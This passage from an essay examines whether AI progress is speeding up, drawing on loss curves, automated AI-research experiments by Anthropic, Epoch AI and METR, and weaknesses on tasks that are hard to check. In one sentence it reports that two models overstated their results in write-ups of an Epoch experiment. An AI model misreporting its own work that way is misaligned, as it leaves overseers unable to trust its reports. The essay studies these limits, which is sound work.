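The faster fall in loss could still be a one-time recovery. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before a model code-named Spud appeared around March 2026. One of OpenAI's founders described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once it had a method that worked, OpenAI could have applied a backlog of ordinary human research and computing capacity it had not yet been able to use. But at the old rate, two years of progress would lower loss by only 0.044, which the new trend achieves in less than four months. A recovery would therefore explain the new trend only if the stall had made the old trend much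 slower than it should have been, or if the unused computing capacity accounts for much of the remaining improvement. Both are possible, and only more models will show whether the faster trend lasts.

Better prediction doesn't translate directly into more capable systems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, including how to solve science problems and write code. The break in OpenAI's loss curve has no matching break in the indices that combine test results. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how well they use extra output. A model that predicts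 text much better might then gain less than expected on tests if reasoning at length helped it little.

### Can the models invent a method?

The strongest results come from tasks with a fixed goal and a quick way to score each attempt. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

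Anthropic also had Claude agents devise all their own experiments on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

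Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) set a harder test by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

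The models in Epoch's test could measure whether each attempt worked, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain their failure. They needed an idea better than what the field already had, and getting a good score on a mediocre idea didn't lead them to one. They also had to match one of the better recent products of a whole research community, while Anthropic's agents had to beat what two people did in a week. In mathematics, by contrast, models solved hundreds of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Unlike a proof, which has to be right only once, a training method has to keep working on data and models that its inventor hasn't tried.

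In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, though the combination of sound engineering and unconvincing research matches what Anthropic reports about its own work.

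The contest to train NanoGPT quickly has a longer public record. Between 2024 and mid-2025, before agents could contribute much, people cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three, so rapid progress is not necessarily due to AI. Agents' progress, by contrast, soon levelled off in METR's experiment on the same task. An April 2026 study in METR's *Notes* separates the contest's improvements into those made by people and those made by agents. Laboratories don't publish this kind of breakdown for their own methods.

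In another note, from August, METR looked for an acceleration in public counts of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. One advantage of these counts is that no AI company controls them. But they mix trivial discoveries with important ones. For example, the number of software flaws found is rising, but most of them are minor. The note also came out before the large mathematical results of October.

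### Work that is hard to check

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability, and the three that showed it mainly covered programming and mathematics. Epoch notes that laboratories have deliberately targeted these subjects, and that programs can check the answers automatically, which makes the subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. The acceleration might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

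Automatic checks can also overstate how well the models program. METR found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

On tasks that depend on judgement in METR's November tests, models failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff considered useful and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last. But a typical task of this kind, such as choosing a research direction, offers little to practise on, because success is vague or takes a long time to show.

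Anthropic has some evidence that its models are getting better at choosing the next step in a research session. It collected 129 moments from real sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed each model only what had happened up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The improvement over five months is more informative than either score, because researchers are easier to beat at moments chosen for their mistakes than in general. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing what to study for a year.

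Anthropic argues that progress would continue to compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because people would spend most of their time choosing them and Claude would do the rest of the work. The company estimates that choosing directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If the share is 5% and everything else became instantaneous, researchers could work at most 20 times as fast. By Redwood's formula, that would make AI progress a little under four times as fast if computing power kept growing as before. A laboratory would need more chips, or models that could do some of the choosing, to go beyond that.
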